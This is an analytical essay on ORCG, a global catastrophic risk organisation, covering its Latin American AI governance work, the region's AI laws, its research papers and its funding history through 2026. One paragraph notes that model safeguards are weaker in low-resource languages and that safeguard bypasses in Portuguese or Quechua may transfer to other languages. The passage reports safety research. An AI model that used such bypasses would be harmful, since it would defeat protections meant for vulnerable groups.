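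*On the global importance of Latin America in AI governance*, an ORCG research note listed in the review, gives five reasons why the region might matter to AI governance worldwide: it could attract companies that provide computing power, it has a strong diplomatic tradition, AI could cause large-scale harm to its societies, it has technical talent, and it could pass influential laws. ORCG presented all five as possibilities, which can now be tested against two more years of events.

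The World Economic Forum (2025) argued that Latin America could become the world's leading supplier of clean energy for AI, by hosting data centres or exporting green hydrogen. In October 2025 OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a large data centre in Argentina. But the chips come from abroad. LACIGF's *Geopolítica de la infraestructura digital* reports that one speaker at a regional forum on internet governance put Nvidia's share of the world market for AI chips at over 85 per cent. Hosting data centres would give a government influence over safety only if it attached conditions to the permit, and governments competing for the same investment have a reason to keep conditions light.

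In 1967 the Treaty of Tlatelolco created the first nuclear-weapon-free zone in a large populated area, and Latin American states later helped set up a permanent support unit for the Biological Weapons Convention. The region has also held many discussions about AI. Civil society groups and universities agreed on a common position, *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026), before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. EEAS's *EU-LAC Digital Alliance* (2025) reports another round of talks between the EU and Latin America and the Caribbean. However, the regional initiatives reviewed in Brookings' *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America* do not require countries to regulate in any particular way and need more detail. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a Brazilian researcher's 2026 survey of the field,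 found that no Latin American government belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes, even as an observer. Tlatelolco applied to the region's own territory, whereas Latin American states have no comparable control over frontier AI.

ORCG's point about risks to society has held up best. The same researcher notes that models' safeguards work less well in languages with little training data. A team at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil built MiJaBench, a test in English and Portuguese, and found that how often a model refuses harmful requests can depend heavily on which minority they target. Ways to bypass a model's safeguards in Portuguese or Quechua may also work elsewhere, so researchers in the region can find faults that English-speaking developers miss. This makes Latin America useful to AI safety, but it doesn't give the region's governments more power over developers.

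Digital Watch's *Latin America struggling to join the global AI race* reports that many skilled professionals emigrate, and that the region has about 8 per cent of the world's people but attracts 1 per cent of AI investment. According to the Brazilian survey, two of the best-known training programmes in AI safety, Condor Camp and a fellowship in Mexico City, have closed. A community in Buenos Aires has grown to a couple of hundred members and publishes research, much of it from weekend competitions, but no university in the region has a laboratory for technical AI safety. An Argentine who moves to London to test models still makes AI safer, but adds less to the expertise that governments in the region can call on, which ORCG's argument requires.

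### Laws and bills since the review

In *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe*, Gutiérrez and Hurtado (2026) counted 716 AI laws, rules and bills in 23 Latin American and Caribbean countries and territories up to July 2026. More than four-fifths had been begun since 2023, and legislatures and agencies had approved 113. Only 109 of the 716 are general laws or bills on AI. Many of the rest deal with one problem, such as crimes committed with AI.

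Another ORCG note for 2024 described two trends in the region's regulation, a risk-based approach and foreign influence. It also named two difficulties, making that approach work and building strong institutions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Regulation in Latin America* supports this reading. It found that most of the general bills sort AI systems by risk but differ over who should supervise them.

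Peru shows both difficulties. In 2023 it passed a short law to promote AI, followed by detailed rules in September 2025. The rules came into force on 22 January 2026 and take effect in stages until 2030. They ban some uses of AI and restrict high-risk ones. But only public bodies have to carry out an impact assessment for high-risk systems, and the lead authority cannot punish private companies.

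Chile's government rewrote a general bill along the lines of the EU Act in 2024, but Gutiérrez and Hurtado now rate its political prospects as low. Brazil's bill, PL 2338, is the most ambitious. It covers general-purpose models and systemic risk and would require reports of serious incidents. It was still waiting for a vote in the lower house when the Brazilian survey appeared in 2026. The slow pace has an advantage, according to Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers*, because countries without established rules can still choose ones that suit them.

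These laws and bills borrow heavily from the EU, so the transfer that ORCG put last in its theory of change is happening, largely because of the EU's own influence. But they leave out the part ORCG worked on. The Brazilian survey found no compute threshold and no rule on loss of control in any of the main laws and bills. This is understandable, because no company in the region trains models near 10²⁵ operations. A threshold could still apply to foreign models sold there, but it would need an agency able to check them, and no country in the region has a working AI safety institute.

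### Research on AI risk

Two of ORCG's academic papers deal with how people think about AI risk. The first, *Systematic Review of Risk Taxonomies Associated with Artificial Intelligence*, compares 36 studies and combines them into a single classification of threats and risk vectors, the routes by which AI could lead to harm. It concludes that researchers need to pay more attention to emerging risks, connect work on present harms with work on future ones, and explore in more depth how AI could bring about a catastrophe. The last gap is the most awkward for ORCG, which asks officials to prepare for events whose course nobody has described well. A review of this kind can't establish how likely any of the risks are.

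*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, which ORCG had submitted to a Colombian journal, is about how the United States has come to treat AI as a matter of national security. "Securitization" is a term from international relations for presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures. The paper contrasts this focus on threats with a focus on risks. A government that sees a threat looks for an enemy and may try to stay ahead of China by building faster, while one that sees a risk asks what could go wrong with anyone's system, including its own, and has more reason to cooperate. ORCG prefers the risk-based view because it allows for uncertainty and leaves room for multilateral solutions. This view also suits the governments of ORCG's region, which are not in the AI race and have more to gain from shared rules.

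### The two reviews side by side

Both reviews are mainly lists of publications, events and contacts. The 2024 review is more boastful and names more partners. In it, ORCG calls itself "a leading voice" on catastrophic risks and reports "stakeholder engagement" with the OECD, EuroHPC and AESIA, among others, which could mean brief or extensive contact. ORCG was still working out joint projects with some of these bodies for 2025.

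The lists also overlap, so adding up the two years' totals would overstate the output. At least two of the five academic papers in the 2024 review, one on risk taxonomies and one on food in Argentina, were already listed as accepted in the 2023 review. The Latin America report counts for 2024 because of its new prologue.

In its 2024 review, ORCG mentioned a paper and an exercise on food in Argentina, and reported that it was working to get its recommendations into the plans of several South American governments. It did not say whether Argentina's disaster plan had kept anything from the chapter ORCG contributed in 2023.

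Neither review sets targets for the following year or has a section on mistakes. ORCG looked back on its EU work in the retrospective and in a short talk called "5 Lessons from the EU AI Act". But a donor who read only the reviews would not learn that ORCG's advice on the Spanish sandbox came late, or that the EU set a higher compute threshold than Bas had advised.

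## Funding and ORCG's record since the 2024 review

ORCG was short of money from the start. Before it had a paid team, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales asked for $733,000 to cover 2023, or about $61,000 a month. It also wanted a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that accepts donations on behalf of a smaller project. Its donation page names Players Philanthropy Fund, a charitable trust in Maryland, as its sponsor, so American donors can deduct their gifts from tax. When Sevilla and colleagues introduced the new staff in March 2023, the organization had enough money for three months.

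Riesgos Catastróficos Globales appealed to the Forum for funding on 1 August 2023. Sevilla wrote that the major fundraising efforts had failed and that only gifts from private individuals were keeping the organisation open. He asked for $87,000 for the six months from October, or $14,500 a month, which was less than a quarter of the original budget. Without it, the staff would have to stop work by the end of September.

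They kept working, and Bas published his position paper on the AI Act in October. The first annual review followed in December and led to at least one gift. On the donation page *Join Tessa to support Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (RCG)*, the donor describes deciding to give after reading the review.

Sevilla's appeal is also a reason to be careful with fundraising posts. He wrote that Argentina's next disaster plan would be the first in the world with a section on a sudden loss of sunlight. Four months later, ORCG could report only a chapter in the manual for the plan's drafters.

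### The assessment on Manifund

ORCG also sought funding in the summer of 2023 on Manifund, which gives some people, called regrantors, a budget to pass on to projects of their choice. One reader left a careful assessment of the proposal there and praised the senior staff. The reader had worked a little with García, found him clear-thinking and resistant to groupthink, and admired Sevilla's work at Epoch. The projects seemed reasonable to the reader, who could easily imagine them changing policy in the countries concerned.

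The writer doubted how much that would reduce catastrophic risk. Even in a 95th-percentile outcome, the projects did not seem to tackle the most important bottlenecks in AI and biosecurity. The writer suggested that ORCG's real value might lie in mentoring junior staff or building a Spanish-speaking community around these risks, and was optimistic about mentoring but unsure what a larger community would be worth.

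The writer was probably Joel Becker, an economist and AI researcher. ORCG addressed its reply to "Joel", and Becker was a regrantor at the time. His Manifund profile, *Joel Becker*, lists no donation to ORCG.

In its reply on Manifund, ORCG said that in its best case, several Spanish-speaking countries would include its most promising themes in their national risk plans, and it would have many more partnerships and stable finances. It did not explain how this would remove a bottleneck in AI or biosecurity, which was the point of the question. It could have argued that the objection did not apply to food supply, its strongest subject.

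ORCG gave a better answer on mentoring. It had developed training modules, and staff who had known little about global catastrophic risks were contributing to reports within a couple of months. Sevilla and García did much of the mentoring and had little time, so the programme could not grow much. ORCG was unsure whether to prioritise community building over its other work. Bas's rise from intern to AI Policy Lead supports the case for mentoring, but he arrived with a master's degree and think-tank experience, so his rise wasn't due to ORCG alone.

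The reply also mentions two contacts that ORCG left out of its theory of change. The staff were in touch with an expert who was due to oversee discussions on foundation models in September, during Spain's presidency of the Council, and with a member of the European Parliament. The latter was probably García del Blanco, who wrote the foreword to the Spanish report. The expert matters more, because that contact gives ORCG a plausible route into the negotiations on the subject of its position paper. ORCG did not name the expert, and it may not have changed the expert's mind.

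Another regrantor, the forecaster Nuño Sempere, was keener. He had about $50,000 to give away and wrote on Manifund that he was considering giving ORCG a large part of it. He thought the research was "somewhat valuable" and believed ORCG could greatly strengthen the effective altruism community in Spain and Latin America. He had considered and rejected the argument that ORCG fell below the bar for funding. His profile lists $40,550 in total giving across nine projects. Even that whole amount would have funded ORCG for less than three months at the rate in Sevilla's appeal.

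### Grants for AI and appeals for everything else

Large funders supported ORCG's work on AI. Open Philanthropy, a big US-based grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $110,000 for AI policy research and "science diplomacy" in the EU and Latin America. In October 2024 it recommended another $212,510 over two years for a website called AI Risk Explorer, according to Good Ventures' *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales*. Longview Philanthropy supported the work on the Code of Practice, though ORCG did not publish the amount. The two Open Philanthropy grants total $322,510, which would have paid for the whole organisation for 22 months at the monthly rate in the August 2023 appeal, but ORCG had to spend the money on AI.

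By November 2024, ORCG had secured funding for its AI work and expected to achieve more in 2025. But it warned that most of its planned projects on pandemics, food and general risk management would very likely not go ahead without donations. In April 2025, it issued what it called an emergency call. All its projects outside AI were now at risk, and it wanted at least $55,000 within a month to decide whether to continue them.

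The two appeals list different projects. The budgets below are in thousands of dollars.

| Project | November 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the OECD's framework on emerging risks into practice | 100–150 | 60–250 |
| Food security in Brazil | 40–60 | 50–85 |
| Biosecurity workshop in Mexico | not listed | 38–78 |
| Exercise on food with Argentine officials | 55–85 | not listed |
| Study of Mexican hospitals' response to COVID-19 | 25–40 | not listed |
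| Paper on training for the Biological Weapons Convention | 35–60 | not listed |
| Pandemic preparedness under the North American trade agreement | 25–40 | not listed |
| Total | 280–435 | 148–413 |

The $55,000 minimum was very low. It would have paid for the cheapest version of either the Brazilian project or the Mexican workshop, but not both, and it would have fallen just short of the smallest version of the OECD work. ORCG presented the sum as a test of whether funders wanted this work at all. By April, four of the six projects from November were no longer on the list, and ORCG did not explain whether it had found money for them or given them up.

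The OECD project has the most bearing on AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, has a framework for managing "emerging critical risks", meaning new dangers that governments' existing plans may not cover. ORCG's first idea was a step-by-step handbook for officials on who should do what. By April it was working directly with the delegations of Spain, Colombia, Chile and Costa Rica. It proposed to help them hold workshops about possible futures, rank their priorities, rehearse emergencies and write plans they could adapt as risks changed.

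The example risks in ORCG's unfunded risk management project included advanced AI, so the project was one of ORCG's best chances of getting AI into national risk plans. Funders who paid for AI governance but not risk management left it out, even though it involved both.

### The choice between AI and other risks

ORCG's main argument for a balanced portfolio was that AI safety already had plenty of donors while the other fields were short of money. The gap has since grown. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that Timaeus, an AI safety research group, got its first $143,000 from regrantors in August 2023, when ORCG was appealing for $87,000. Timaeus later merged with another group, Resolution, and Coefficient Giving awarded them $160 million. That is about 2,900 times what ORCG asked for in its emergency call, a sum that could have kept a project going.

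In April 2025 ORCG added that progress in AI makes the other risks worse. It could raise tensions between states, weaken nuclear deterrence, speed up the design of biological weapons and make infrastructure easier to attack. On this view, a country that prepares for a pandemic or a nuclear winter is also preparing for some of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

Cremades (2026) describes a ranking, published in *One Earth*, of 15 emerging or overlooked contributors to global catastrophic risk. AI in nuclear weapons systems ranked first, governments too weak to act second, and global food system failures that lead to famine third. Five of the 15 centre on AI and six on climate change. Nearly all of them depend on institutions' ability to respond, which ORCG tries to improve. Because the researchers were looking for neglected issues, their ranking does not show which risks are largest overall.

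The case for concentrating on AI starts from how soon it could cause harm and how severe that harm could be. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which panellists answer the same questions in rounds and see a summary of the others' answers between rounds. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If that is roughly right, a small organisation has good reason to work only on AI. However, the panellists were AI experts, who may rate the danger higher than others would because they study it for a living. They also did not compare AI with pandemics or nuclear war.

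Another reason to concentrate is that a handful of people can't keep up with EU technology law, Mexican hospitals and Brazilian agriculture at once. Each new subject needs its own contacts and expertise.

ORCG, though, should choose its work based more on where it can change something than on which risk is largest. Latin American governments control their own food reserves and farm policy, but not frontier AI. Private donors had kept the organisation open while it wrote the chapter for Argentina, its most specific policy result. In the EU, it was one of many groups trying to influence policy. On this evidence, the projects in the emergency call were worth the small sums ORCG asked for, and its funders' preference for AI reflects their own priorities more than where ORCG did best.

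### AI Risk Explorer

Open Philanthropy describes AI Risk Explorer as a website with curated information on AI risk scenarios, meant to help policymakers and researchers make better decisions. A scenario describes how a harm might come about, such as how a model that gives good advice on growing viruses could lead to an outbreak. ORCG had reviewed the research and found too little work on how AI could lead to a catastrophe, so the site was a sensible next project. The site belongs to the second step of the theory of change, understanding.

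The grant is about $8,900 a month, which suggests a very small team. Neither Open Philanthropy's description nor ORCG's 2024 review names the people in charge. Bas, who led most of ORCG's AI research, is the most likely candidate. The review also lists a conference poster on assessing AI risk through forecasts, which may have presented an early version of the site's method.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which is better known than ORCG, has since built something similar. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (April 2026) presented a free online tool that shows descriptions of a chosen type of risk alongside real incidents and relevant laws and policies. ORCG's site would need to offer something else, such as well-argued scenarios or material for Spanish-speaking officials. ORCG has not reported on its Manifund page what the site has published or who uses it.

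### Activity in 2025 and 2026

ORCG published its previous review on Manifund and the EA Forum, but there is no sign of a review for 2025 on either site. By November 2026 it had added no later report to its Manifund page. In May 2026, the newest post on Guillem Bas's EA Forum profile was still the emergency call of April 2025. Bas co-wrote both earlier reviews, so a third would probably have appeared on his profile by then.

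The post making the emergency call scored 69 points from readers' votes, about twice as many as the 2024 review, but nobody commented on it, and ORCG did not follow it up in either place. These pages therefore don't show whether ORCG received the $55,000, whether the work with the four OECD delegations continued, or which projects ended.

The staff had changed somewhat by then. Sevilla, who had co-founded the organisation with García in 2021, was no longer credited on its posts from November 2024 on. García became director, according to Manifund's *Juan B. García Martínez*. Torres, Ulloa, Tinoco and Bas, all from the first paid team, signed the emergency call with García and Michelle Bruno, who had worked on an earlier report about disease outbreaks in Guatemala. Salinas, Tiznado and Castillo did not sign, though they may still have worked there.

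In May 2026 Bas's profile listed him as AI Policy Lead at ORCG. This is weak evidence that the organisation was still active, since people often forget to update their profiles. ORCG could have stopped posting on the Forum without closing, because many of its posts there were partly appeals for money, and a team funded by AI grants had less need to write them. But ORCG had described its AI work as funded only through 2025, and the two-year grant for AI Risk Explorer dated from October 2024. The AI work would also have been running out of money by late 2026, unless ORCG spent slowly or found new funders.
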